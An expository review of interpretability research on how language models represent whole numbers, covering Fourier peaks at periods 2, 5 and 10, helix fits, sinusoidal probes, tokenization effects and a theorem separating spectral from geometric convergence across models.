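# Shared geometric representations of numbers, time and space across language models

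## What a shared geometry is, and three explanations for it

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Inside the network, each piece corresponds to a vector, a list of usually a thousand or more numbers that marks a point in a space with as many dimensions. These points form shapes. The twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order, and historical years lie along a curve. For cities, a weighted sum of the vector's entries gives latitude or longitude. Whole numbers lie on several circles at once and also along a line ordered by size.

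Separately trained models share these shapes. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, note that months, years and places take the same forms across a range of architectures and tasks. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, find the same repeating patterns in the number vectors of GPT-2, DeepSeek-V3 and Mamba, which does not use the Transformer design that underlies most large language models. Nobody built the circles into these models, and the circles could come from the text the models learned from, the calculations they have to carry out, or the way engineers design and train networks.

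### Tokens, vectors and how to read them

A separate program called a tokenizer first cuts text into tokens, which can be words, word pieces, punctuation marks or chunks of digits. The model stores one learned vector, the token embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. This vector is the same wherever the token appears, so "March" has one embedding for both the month and the demonstration. The network's layers then mix in the surrounding context. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state, and it can differ between the two senses of "March".

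Tokenizers differ in how they split numbers. The standard method, byte pair encoding, builds a vocabulary by repeatedly merging the most common neighbouring pieces. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) describes how this treats digits haphazardly, so that 710 may get its own token while 711 does not. Developers later imposed rules. PaLM, the first two Llama generations and Mistral split numbers into single digits, while GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 split them into chunks of three from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Newer models still differ. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026) lists Qwen among the digit-by-digit models and the newer Llama versions among those with a token for every number of up to three digits. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that the number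 99 takes one token in Llama-3, two in Gemma and Qwen, and three in Mistral and Phi, which add a token for the leading space.

Tokenization matters for any comparison of number geometry. Llama-3 gives each whole number from 0 to 999 one token, so researchers can examine its stored embedding for 37 before the network computes anything. Qwen splits numbers into digits, so it has separate embeddings for 3 and 7, and any representation of 37 as a quantity must be in a hidden state computed after it has processed both digits. Tokenization also affects arithmetic. When Singh and Strouse used commas to make GPT-3.5 split long numbers into chunks from the right, its accuracy on addition rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, with no change to the model.

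People can't see a space of several thousand dimensions directly, so researchers use two tools. The first is principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The ring appears when the twelve month vectors are plotted on the first two of these directions. The second tool is the linear probe. To test for latitude, a researcher fits a linear regression from city vectors to known latitudes and then tries it on cities left out of the fit. R² is the share of the variation in latitude that the probe predicts. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average latitude every time.

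For a category, such as a number's last digit, the probe is a linear classifier, usually scored with Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that chance counts as 0. With ten equally common digits, a probe that is right 55% of the time has a kappa of 50%. A good score means that a weighted sum can extract the information, though the model itself may never do so.

### The number 37 on three circles and a line

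The most prominent circles for numbers have periods of 2, 5 and 10. On the circle of period 10, counting upward goes once around every ten steps, so a number's position depends only on its last digit, and 37 sits at seven tenths of a turn. On the circle of period 5, 37 leaves a remainder of 2 and sits at two fifths of a turn. The circle of period 2 has only two occupied points, one for even numbers and one for odd, and 37 is at the odd one. The numbers 47 and 937 have the same positions as 37 on all three circles, but they are at different points on the line, where position increases with the size of the number.

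| Number | Position on the line | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 37 | 180° | 144° | 252° |
| 38 | 38 | 0° | 216° | 288° |
| 47 | 47 | 180° | 144° | 252° |
| 32 | 32 | 0° | 144° | 72° |

Each circle takes up two dimensions, one for the cosine of the angle and one for the sine, so 37 is at (−0.31, −0.95) on the period-10 circle. A line combined with a circle traces a helix, and researchers use that name for the whole arrangement.

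The two smaller circles make a difference to a linear probe, even though the last digit already determines whether a number is odd. Odd and even digits alternate around the period-10 circle, so no single straight cut separates them there, but one is enough on the period-2 circle.

To find such circles without knowing the periods in advance, researchers take the vectors for 0, 1, 2 and so on in order and decompose them into waves along the number line. A pattern that repeats every ten numbers produces unusually high power, called a Fourier peak, at period 10.

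### What "shared" can mean

If two models both represent the months as a ring, they share a type of structure. Most of the published findings on numbers, months and years concern this kind of agreement. Two models can agree in this way even if one uses vectors with four times as many dimensions as the other's and their rings differ in size and orientation.

Matching distances is a stricter test than matching order. On a perfect circle, December is 1.41 times as far from June as it is from March. Flattening the circle into an oval changes that ratio but keeps the months in order, so two models can arrange the months in the same order around a ring and still fail the stricter test. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that a claim of convergence cannot be true or false until someone specifies what they are comparing and which differences they will ignore.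 It adds that models with different widths, tokenizers and training objectives generally cannot reach exact metric agreement. Other criteria fall between order and exact distance, such as having the same nearest neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that tests based on neighbourhoods and tests based on distances can give different results, and that the training procedure and objective determine which tests independently trained models pass reliably from run to run.

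Two models can also differ in whether they use a geometry they share. Both might hold identical rings of months, but only one might use the ring to work out what comes five months after November. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, give a related example from reasoning problems rather than numbers. They trained a probe on one model's hidden states to predict whether that model would answer a problem correctly, then applied it to a second model. Across pairs of models, the probe was right 66% of the time. Removing the directions it relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' predictions, so the information it read had little effect on their output. However, the evidence that the models shared this information is weak, because always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time.

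### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The puzzle about circles is a narrow case of a broader claim. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that neural networks trained on different data, and even on different media such as text and images, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main measure took an item's ten nearest neighbours in one model and counted how many were also among its nearest neighbours in another. Agreement between language and vision models rose as the language models improved, but it reached only 0.16 out of a maximum of 1, and they left open whether that counts as strong. Later work has weakened the claim. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wider and deeper networks score as more similar by chance alone. They estimated the chance level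 by shuffling which image went with which caption. Correcting for it largely removed the upward trend in centered kernel alignment, a score that compares all the pairwise similarities in one model with those in another. That score's correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. But even the neighbour result looks coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the pool of candidate neighbours from 1,024 items to 15 million, and text–image overlap dropped from 0.135 to 0.008. Overlap between models of the same medium held up much better, so this criticism applies less to comparisons between language models. All of these scores average over whole datasets, though, so they are little help in judging whether two models both arrange the months in a ring.

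### Data, task or design

The simplest explanation is that the geometry comes from the training text. Karkada and colleagues observe that how often two months appear near each other in writing depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and that a learner which compresses these counts into vectors will arrange the months in a circle. If that is the cause, the geometry should appear in any learner of the same text, including word2vec, a 2013 method that learns one fixed vector per word from the words around it and has no deep network. The geometry should also change when the text changes. However, many words besides the names of the months, such as "harvest" and "Christmas", also carry information about the calendar. The circle could therefore remain after a researcher deleted every sentence that mentions two months together, and this would not be evidence against the data explanation.

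Another possibility is that models develop the geometry because it helps them perform a task. Circles suit arithmetic because they turn addition into rotation. For example, adding 5 to 37 means moving half a turn around the period-10 circle, from 7 to 2, which is the last digit of 42. If this explanation is right, the geometry should depend on what the model must compute. A network trained on a different task should represent the same numbers in a different shape, and a network that has never seen English text should still develop circles if they help with its arithmetic. In language models, the effect of the task is hard to separate from the effect of the data, because all of them are trained to predict the next token and the text determines what that requires. A column of sums on a web page, for instance, is both data about numbers and an arithmetic task.

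The third candidate is the network's design, or the optimizer, which is the rule that adjusts the network's weights during training. If this explanation is right, networks trained on identical data will differ when an engineer swaps one design or optimizer for another. Usama and Chang report that untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity to one another, against 0.612 for trained ones, which suggests that design contributes to the resemblance. But they used centered kernel alignment without the correction for chance that Gröger and colleagues recommend, so part of that resemblance may come from the measure. Design alone can hardly put the months in calendar order, since the embeddings of March and April are unrelated lists of random numbers before training. It can, however, affect which regularities in the text end up in the vectors, and how cleanly.

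These explanations can all be partly right, and the tokenizer is a factor in more than one of them. It determines what counts as a single item in the data. It also determines whether the answer to a sum is one token or several, which changes the calculation the model has to learn.

Surveys of released models cannot show which of the three explanations is right, however many models they cover. Developers train these models on overlapping collections of web text, in which nearly all numbers are in base ten. Most of the models are Transformers trained with similar optimizers. Huh and colleagues themselves list shared research habits and a preference for designs that run well on available hardware as possible sources of convergence. We would therefore expect such models to agree under any of the three explanations. Disagreement is just as hard to interpret. If the number vectors of Llama-3 and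 Qwen differ, the cause could be the tokenizer, the training text, the size of the network or any of a dozen choices in the training recipe, because the two models differ in all of these.

Separating the causes requires experiments that change one factor at a time. Fu and colleagues varied the data, the architecture and the optimizer in turn, in networks of about 300 million parameters, most of them trained on the same 10 billion tokens of educational web text. This control limited them to small networks. The largest released model whose number vectors they examined has 671 billion parameters, more than two thousand times as many.

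## How pretrained models represent whole numbers

Researchers have examined the number vectors of models from about a dozen openly released families, and nearly all of these models have patterns that repeat with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Researchers agree less on how to describe the overall arrangement. Some papers describe a helix, and others describe a separate circle for each digit, a straight line or a logarithmic scale.

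### Reading a Fourier spectrum

The first entries of Llama-3's embeddings for 0 to 999, taken in numerical order, make a series of 1,000 values. The discrete Fourier transform measures how much of the variation in such a series comes from a wave of each possible period. Fu and colleagues apply it to every entry of the vectors at once:

F(ν) = (1/√N) · Σ e(n) · exp(−2πiνn), summed over n = 0, 1, …, N − 1

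Here e(n) is the embedding of the number n, N is how many numbers there are, and ν is the frequency in cycles per number, so a frequency of 0.1 corresponds to a period of 10. The exponential combines a cosine wave and a sine wave, so F(ν) is large when the embeddings rise and fall in step with either. The power at a frequency is the sum of the squared magnitudes of the entries of F(ν). A Fourier peak is a frequency where the power is clearly higher than at neighbouring frequencies. Fu and colleagues divide each spectrum by its median, which puts different models on a common scale.

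A pattern that repeats every ten numbers can produce several peaks, because it is the sum of a constant and waves with periods 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. If a model's number embeddings included ten unrelated learned vectors, one for each last digit, the power would be spread roughly evenly over these periods. If some peaks are much stronger than others, the vectors must be related. Extra power at period 2, for example, means that even digits resemble one another more than they resemble odd ones.

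The result can also depend on how many numbers are analyzed, because the transform only tests waves that complete a whole number of cycles in the sample. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a clear peak at period 2 when they analyzed the representations of 360 numbers in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model released in 2021. The peak disappeared when they used 361 numbers, because none of the waves tested on an odd number of values has a period of exactly 2. They call this sensitivity a limitation and treat their spectra as preliminary evidence.

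### From GPT-2-XL to DeepSeek-V3

Much of the later work builds on *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (Zhou, Fu and colleagues, 2024), a study of GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The Fourier spectrum of the model's embeddings for the numbers 0 to 520, each of which has its own token, has peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Ten arbitrary labels for the last digit would generally also produce a peak at period 3.33, which is absent, so the embeddings contain more structure than such labels. When the researchers grouped the embeddings by similarity, the numbers clustered by size and by whether they were multiples of 10. Other pretrained models had similar spectra, and Zhou and colleagues suggested that the peaks were a common feature of such models.

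Most of the same researchers then tested that suggestion on a wider and newer set of models. Fu and colleagues computed spectra for the Transformers GPT-2, GPT-OSS, Llama-3, Llama-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and for four models that they class as non-Transformers: Mamba, Falcon-Mamba, xLSTM and Kimi-Linear. The spectra of all nine models had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. Mamba and Falcon-Mamba don't use attention, the mechanism a Transformer uses to draw on earlier tokens, so attention can't be necessary for the peaks.

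The peaks are limited evidence of learning, because Fu and colleagues also found them in simple word vectors and in counts of how often each number occurs in text. A peak doesn't guarantee that a linear probe can sort numbers by remainder. But in the eight released models they tested, linear probes recovered remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly.

### The helix and how well it fits

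Kantamneni and Tegmark combined the repeating patterns with a line for magnitude in a single formula. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and they used hidden states rather than embeddings because earlier work had shown that a model's first layer matters for processing numbers. After that layer in GPT-J, the first principal component of the numbers 0 to 99 was close to a straight line in numerical order, and the spectrum had its peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. They modelled the hidden state for a number a as

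helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/Tₖ), sin(2πa/Tₖ)]

The brackets hold the number itself, for the line, and a cosine and a sine for each circle. The researchers settled on four periods, 2, 5, 10 and 100, which gives nine values in total. For 37 they are 37, −1, 0, −0.81, 0.59, −0.31, −0.95, −0.68 and 0.73. The matrix C turns these nine values into a full hidden state. To find C at each layer, the researchers reduced the hidden states to 100 principal components, used linear regression to predict those components from the nine values, and converted the result back to the full number of dimensions.

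The period of 100 has weaker support than the other three. Kantamneni and Tegmark included it because the spectrum was strong there and because people write numbers in base ten, but they said they were cautious about long periods. They also fitted the helix only to the numbers 0 to 99, which go around that circle once, so the fit can't show that the pattern repeats. The sine part of the circle also pointed in a similar direction to the line, so the two partly describe the same variation. Testing larger numbers could have shown whether the pattern repeats, but GPT-J's first principal component jumps at 100, which suggests that the model represents three-digit numbers in a different region of the space.

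The researchers judged the fit by its effect on the model's answers. They replaced GPT-J's hidden state for one of the numbers in an addition problem with the version reconstructed from the helix. At the best layer, this raised the correct answer's score 86% as much as inserting the real hidden state did. Reconstructions from nine principal components reached 73%, and those from a polynomial reached 37%. The result also held for numbers left out of the fit, and it disappeared when the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers before fitting. The helix therefore captures most of what GPT-J uses when it adds. Principal components did better than the helix on integer division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, so the hidden states contain useful structure that the helix leaves out.

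### Comparing number vectors across models

Two models can have the same Fourier peaks and still arrange their numbers quite differently. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) measured the agreement between models' arrangements more directly, using the embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. All eight have a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999.

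They first used representational similarity analysis. For each model, they computed how similar each number's vector was to every other number's, then checked whether the most similar pairs in one model were also the most similar in another. As a baseline, they did the same with 1,000 random word pieces that appear in all the vocabularies. In every pair of models, the similarities matched more closely for numbers than for the random word pieces. The match was weaker for some models, especially those in the Phi family.

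Random word pieces are a weak baseline for the similarity scores. Two models that only placed numbers in order of size would probably represent numbers more similarly than they represent random word pieces. The scores therefore show that the models share some structure for numbers, but not how much of it comes from the circles.

For the second measure, Štefánik and colleagues ranked the frequencies in each model's embeddings by strength and counted how many of the strongest ones each pair of models shared. Every pair shared all of the top 63. A series of 1,000 values has about 500 distinct frequencies, so two random rankings would share only about eight of their top 63. The researchers chose 63 after seeing the results, because it was the largest cut-off that gave perfect agreement, so the perfect score partly reflects that choice. Even so, an overlap this large is very unlikely to be luck.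 Agreement weakens further down the rankings, and past roughly 250 frequencies, where the order for numbers is mostly noise, the random word pieces agreed more than the numbers did.

### Recovering the exact number

If the waves are precise enough, it should be possible to work out which number a vector stands for. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, tried this on embeddings from the same three families, with models of 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They faced an awkward problem. Each model has only one embedding for 412, so if they kept it aside for testing, an ordinary classifier would have no examples of 412 to learn from. They solved this by building waves into the probe:

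f(x) = (W_out S)ᵀ (W_in x)

W_in compresses the embedding x to 100 values. S is a fixed table of sines and cosines with an entry for every number from 0 to 999, and W_out combines the sines and cosines in each entry into a template of 100 values. The probe predicts the number whose template best matches the compressed embedding. All the templates are made from the same waves, so the probe can identify a number such as 412 without any training on it.

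This sinusoidal probe consistently beat linear, exponential and binary-digit probes, and it was close to perfect for most models. In Llama 3 1B it got only 0, 4, 977 and 999 wrong. It scored zero on random vectors and when the researchers shuffled the embeddings among the numbers, so its accuracy on the real embeddings was not simply due to being flexible enough to fit any data.

OLMo 2 32B was the exception. Its embeddings had little of the wave pattern, its spectrum had a high background of other frequencies, and the sinusoidal probe did badly on it. Yet the model got only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. Accurate arithmetic therefore does not require regular waves in the embeddings, although later layers could still construct them. When Štefánik and colleagues later claimed that the representations are "almost perfectly universal", they had left out models above 30 billion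 parameters because of hardware limits. This excluded OLMo 2 32B, the one clear counterexample their group had already found.

To follow numbers through a model's layers, Štefánik and colleagues built a stricter probe:

f(x) = Sᵀ (W_in x), where S = w_a · sin(w_φ + w_f · r)

In this version, r runs through the numbers 0 to 999, and each compressed value corresponds to exactly one sine wave. Training sets the wave's frequency (w_f), starting point (w_φ) and height (w_a). The earlier probe could mix its fixed waves into other shapes, so its success was weaker evidence that the underlying pattern was a wave.

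Both probes were tested on hidden states for numbers in about 700,000 passages of ordinary text, including recipes, legal timelines, medical codes and maths problems. Across the layers of six models, accuracy on numbers the probes had not been trained on was above 90% in most cases. Nearly all the results below 80% came from the first and last layers. Numbers are harder to extract there because the information is spread over many features that also encode other information about the text, whereas in the middle layers a few features encode the entire number.

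How well the probes worked depended heavily on the text used to train them. In Llama 3.2 1B, probes trained on ordinary passages also worked on arithmetic prompts, but probes trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on ordinary passages. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix to numbers in addition problems, so it may not describe numbers in ordinary text, such as a recipe, equally well.

Probes also transferred between layers. A probe trained on a single middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B could decode numbers from the other middle layers, though not reliably from the first or last. In all six models, a probe trained on every layer except one was close to 100% accurate on the omitted layer, as long as that was an intermediate layer. Each layer of a Transformer adds its output to a running total, so a number's representation persists unless some layer overwrites it. Štefánik and colleagues attribute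 most of the agreement between layers to this.

Numbers above 999 take more than one token in these models, so the last token's hidden state also has to hold information about the earlier digits. For Llama 3.2 1B, the probe recovered the chunk of digits just before the last one 99% of the time. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers of a billion or more, which take more than three tokens, and was near zero for a chunk five places back.

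### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, describe the same kind of hidden states in terms of digits. They trained a separate circular probe for each decimal place, with the ten digits spaced around the circle, and combined the predicted digits into a number. In the best layer of Mistral 7B, this identified every number in their validation set. Accuracy was low in the first three layers, before the model had mixed in much context. Probes trained only on numerals also worked on some number words, correctly identifying up to 68.6% of those from "zero" to "fifty" in Llama 3 8B.

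Both this account and the helix place the last digit on a circle of period 10, but they differ on the tens digit. On the helix's period-100 circle, the position shifts slightly with each successive number, whereas on a tens-digit circle it stays fixed for ten numbers and then jumps.

| Number | Angle on the helix's period-100 circle | Angle on a tens-digit circle |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | 111.6° | 108° |
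| 39 | 140.4° | 108° |
| 40 | 144° | 144° |

One of Kantamneni and Tegmark's checks favours a smooth curve, at least in the early layers of GPT-J. They fitted the period-100 circle to the model's hidden states, leaving out every number that ends in 3, and then looked at where the omitted numbers landed. The number 93 fell between 89 and 95. If the model stored only the tens digit there, 93 should have landed on top of 95. The two descriptions are so similar that a probe built for one will do well on vectors that follow the other. Levy and Geva's high accuracy therefore can't rule out the helix.

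### Straight lines and logarithms

The title of Zhu, Dai and Sui's *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) seems to contradict the circles, and Kadlčík and colleagues present the success of their sinusoidal probe as evidence against its claim. The two papers conflict mostly because they judge probes differently. Zhu, Dai and Sui asked whether a probe's estimate is close to the true value, while Kadlčík and colleagues asked whether it is exactly the right whole number.

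A probe can estimate a number's rough size well and still fail to identify the exact number. For the numbers 0 to 99, an R² of 0.997 still leaves a typical error of about 1.6, so rounding the estimate to the nearest whole number gives the wrong number more often than not. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a line with that R² in GPT-J's hidden states. When they used positions on the line to add numbers, they got fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 right, while GPT-J itself got more than 80%. A model can represent rough size along a line and also have circles that identify the exact number, and the helix formula includes both.

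It is less clear whether the line is evenly spaced. Despite their title, Zhu, Dai and Sui trained their probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each number, for numerical stability. On a logarithmic scale, 10 is as far from 20 as 100 is from 200. AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, reduced hidden states to a single dimension and found that larger numbers were packed more tightly, as they are on a logarithmic scale. They compare this to the logarithmic number line that psychologists have proposed for human perception, particularly in young children.

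*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) also reports linear probes for a number's logarithm. Its probes for Mistral-7B reached an R² above 0.998 on artificial examples that mixed decimals with scientific notation, but 0.51 on numbers in scientific papers. The paper suggests that R² fell because numbers in real documents play many roles, and the model may represent their size in a different set of directions for each role.

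These probe results can't establish whether numbers are spaced linearly or logarithmically. A linear regression can combine many directions in the hidden state, so it may find one combination that predicts a number and another that predicts its logarithm from the same vectors. Distances between vectors are better evidence because they don't depend on training a probe for a chosen target. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) measures these distances and finds that differences between the numbers' logarithms explain 55% to 63% of the variation in distance.

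That result might simply reflect the models separating short numbers from long ones, since a number's logarithm goes up with its digit count. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* tests this and finds that digit count has a real effect but explains only 8% to 15% of the variation. Similar spelling also complicates the result, because earlier work found that models confuse numerical distance with how many characters two numbers share. Spelling is hard to separate from the circles as well. For example, 137 and 937 share their last two digits, which also gives them identical positions on the circles of period 2, 5, 10 and 100.

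*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* argues that the linear and logarithmic findings are compatible, since a probe can still recover the values from a smooth logarithmic scale. A logarithmic curve is also nearly straight over a short range, such as 900 to 999. But the findings still disagree for small numbers. On a logarithmic scale, 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100, which does not fit the nearly straight line that Kantamneni and Tegmark found from 0 to 99. They also found that the distance between two numbers' vectors grows more slowly than the difference between the numbers, which fits a logarithmic scale but also fits points on a circle. The disagreement may come from the choice of models, layers and number ranges, which could be tested with a comparison on the same hidden states.

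### What the agreement leaves unexplained

Štefánik and colleagues suggest that a close match between models could be evidence that network design and optimization cause the shared representation. But their eight models share a training language as well as a design, so the match doesn't favour that explanation over the others. The researchers also note that their results may not apply to models trained mainly on Chinese or Japanese, which often group large numbers by ten thousands.

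Both sinusoidal-probe studies used models with a separate token for each number up to 999, so they can't show the effect of tokenization. The near-perfect agreement among embeddings was found only in models that tokenize numbers this way.

Fu and colleagues' wider survey found peaks in models without attention, which rules out explanations that depend on attention. It can't show which of the features those models still share is responsible for the peaks.

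The exceptions don't settle the cause either. The Phi models differ from Llama and OLMo in both training text and training recipe. OLMo 2 32B seems a better test because smaller models in its family do have the waves, but the comparison includes only one released run of it. Without a second run from a different random starting point, we can't tell whether its irregular embeddings come from its size, a change in its training or chance.

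## Why a periodic signal may not be usable

A Fourier peak at period 10 usually means that the embeddings of numbers ending in 7 differ, on average, from those of numbers ending in other digits. The average doesn't show how much the individual embeddings vary. If the embeddings of 7, 17, 27 and so on vary widely around their average, they can overlap with the embeddings of numbers ending in 6 or 8, and a linear probe won't be able to sort them by last digit.

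Fu and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways models can agree. In spectral convergence, the models' number embeddings have Fourier peaks at the same periods. In geometric convergence, a linear probe can also sort each model's numbers into residue classes, the sets of numbers that leave the same remainder when divided by T. According to their Theorem 1, a probe needs some power at the relevant periods to work, but no amount of power guarantees that it will.

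### Variation between and within classes

The theorem compares two kinds of variation. Suppose that N numbers divide evenly into T residue classes. Let μᵣ be the average embedding of class r, and μ the average of all the embeddings. Between-class scatter measures how far the class averages are from the overall average, and within-class scatter measures how far individual numbers are from their own class average:

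S_B = (1/T) · Σ (μᵣ − μ)(μᵣ − μ)ᵀ, summed over the T classes

S_W = (1/N) · Σ (e(n) − μᵣ)(e(n) − μᵣ)ᵀ, summed over all N numbers, where r is the remainder of n

Both are matrices because the amount of variation can differ by direction. The trace of each matrix, which is the sum of its diagonal entries, gives the total variation over all directions.

Let Φ_T be the total power at the harmonics of T, which are the frequencies 1/T, 2/T, …, (T − 1)/T. Fu and colleagues prove that

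trace(S_B) = Φ_T / N

A remark in the paper's main text puts N on the wrong side of this equation, but the appendix proof has it right. The proof uses the fact that a wave at any of these frequencies has the same value at n and n + T, so it has a single value for each residue class. The Fourier transform multiplies each embedding by the wave and adds up the results, so the total depends only on the class averages. The total power at the other nonzero frequencies comes from variation within classes, and dividing it by N gives the trace of S_W.

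### Zero power

If Φ_T is zero, the between-class scatter is also zero, so every class has the same average embedding. The weighted sums that a linear probe computes then have the same average in every class. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing information from models' vectors, proves that in this case, if the loss is convex, no linear predictor can achieve a lower loss than one that ignores the embedding. Fu and colleagues' probes use logistic regression, which has a convex loss.

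Their theorem makes the slightly stronger claim that no linear probe can beat chance, which is true of probes trained in this way but not of every linear rule. For example, suppose an embedding with a single entry places 0 and 2 at −1, 4 at 2, and the odd numbers 1, 3 and 5 at 0. Even and odd numbers both average 0, so there is no power at period 2. Yet the rule "even if below −0.5" gets five of the six right. Logistic regression would instead give every number a 50% chance of being even. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that nonlinear probes may also still recover a class when all the class averages are equal.

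### Large power without separate classes

To show that large power isn't enough, Fu and colleagues construct embeddings with a single entry:

e(n) = A · (n mod T) + B · ⌊n/T⌋

Here n mod T is the remainder when n is divided by T, and ⌊n/T⌋ is the number of whole times T goes into n. With T = 5, the number 7 has a remainder of 2 and 5 goes into it once, so its embedding is 2A + B.

For the numbers 0 to 24, with T = 5 and A = 1, the class averages are one unit apart because the B term has the same average in every class. The between-class scatter is therefore 2, and the power Φ₅ is 25 × 2 = 50 for any value of B.

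With B = 0.1, the numbers 2, 7, 12, 17 and 22 are at 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4, and the next class starts at 3.0. Four cuts along the line separate the five classes perfectly.

With B = 5, the embedding of 7 is 2 + 5 = 7, and every other number's embedding is also the number itself. The remainders now run 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1 and so on along the line. A linear classifier with five classes can cut the line into at most five intervals, and it gives every number in an interval the same label. That label is right for one number in each complete run of five, and each of the four cuts can add at most one more correct answer. The classifier therefore gets at most 5 + 4 = 9 of the 25 numbers right, or 36%, compared with 20% for guessing. Most of that advantage comes from the small sample. With 1,000 numbers, the limit would be 20.4%.

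This small example has power at period 5 but no peak there, so it would not have misled a researcher looking for peaks. The 50 is a total over four harmonics, and on a plain number line the power falls smoothly as the period gets shorter. Fu and colleagues also give a larger example that does have a peak, using 1,000 numbers with T = 10, A = 5 and B = 31. The best linear classifier for it is right only about 11% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

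### Why direction matters

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, so a probe may be able to use a direction in which the classes overlap less. If the remainder and the B term are on separate axes, 7 is at (2, 5) instead of at 7, and the 25 numbers form a grid. This grid has the same power as the number line at every frequency except zero, which reflects only the overall average. But a probe that uses only the remainder axis can get every remainder right.

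| Embedding of 0 to 24 | Power Φ₅ | Between-class scatter | Within-class scatter | Best linear accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One line, B = 0.1 | 50 | 2 | 0.02 | 100% |
| One line, B = 5 | 50 | 2 | 50 | 36% |
| Two axes, B = 5 | 50 | 2 | 50 | 100% |

The power spectrum can't distinguish the line from the grid because it sums the power across all the embedding's entries, which discards their directions. An online summary by Fu and colleagues puts the two terms of their example on independent axes, but the example only works if both terms lie on the same line, as they do in the proof.

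How well a linear probe can separate the classes depends on the best ratio of between-class to within-class variation in any single direction. Fu and colleagues bound this ratio using the condition number of S_W, which is the largest within-class variation in any direction divided by the smallest. If the condition number is 1, the variation within classes is the same in every direction, and the spectrum determines the best ratio to within a factor of T − 1. If the condition number is large, the numbers in a class form a cloud that is long in some directions and thin in others. A probe can easily separate classes whose averages differ along a thin direction, but the classes overlap if their averages differ only along a long one.

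Classes can still be separable when the condition number is large, but the power is then a poor guide to whether they are. Fu and colleagues found this problem in practice when they trained an LSTM, an older type of network. Its embeddings had clear peaks, but a linear probe could not separate the classes.

### Residue classes in eight released models

Released models could have had the same problem, so Fu and colleagues trained linear probes on the embeddings of eight of them. They scored the probes with Cohen's kappa:

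κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

The 36% limit in the example above is a kappa of 20%.

Each probe had to classify numbers that were not in its training set. This is necessary because a linear classifier can usually fit any labels, even random ones, when the vectors have as many entries as there are examples.

| Model | Parameters | 2, 5 and 10 (lowest score) | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
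| GPT-2 | 124M | 98.5 | −3.5 | 64.5 | −9.4 | 36.9 | −6.9 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 98.4 | −10.4 | 77.6 | −12.8 | 32.0 | −8.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.3B | 99.7 | 34.3 | 95.7 | −7.1 | 29.9 | −2.9 |
| Mamba-2.8B | 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.4 | 96.8 | 5.7 | 49.5 | 30.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2B | 99.9 | 73.7 | 98.8 | −10.1 | 53.6 | −1.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | 7B | 100.0 | 48.5 | 84.0 | −8.1 | 41.4 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8B | 100.0 | 99.8 | 82.0 | −10.2 | 54.5 | 10.5 |
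| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 84.4 | 95.4 | 92.0 |

*Cohen's kappa, in percent, for linear probes that predict the remainder on division by the number at the top of each column.*

The eight models therefore converge geometrically as well as spectrally for 2, 5 and 10. In most of the models, the probes are worse at recovering remainders on division by 4 and 8, which depend on the last two and last three digits respectively. For 7 and 9, most scores are close to chance or below it. A score below zero means the probe did worse than guessing. This may be because numbers of similar size have similar embeddings, but different numbers less than 7 apart never have the same remainder on division by 7.

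DeepSeek-V3 is the clear exception for 7 and 9, and the results for 3 are mixed. Fu and colleagues suggest that these remainders become recoverable in larger or newer models. Among the three Llama models, scores for 3 do rise with size, from 34% to 74% to nearly 100%. But Mamba-2.8B scores twice as high on 3 as Falcon-Mamba-7B, with less than half as many parameters. The models also differ in training text and design, so the table can't show what causes the differences in scores.

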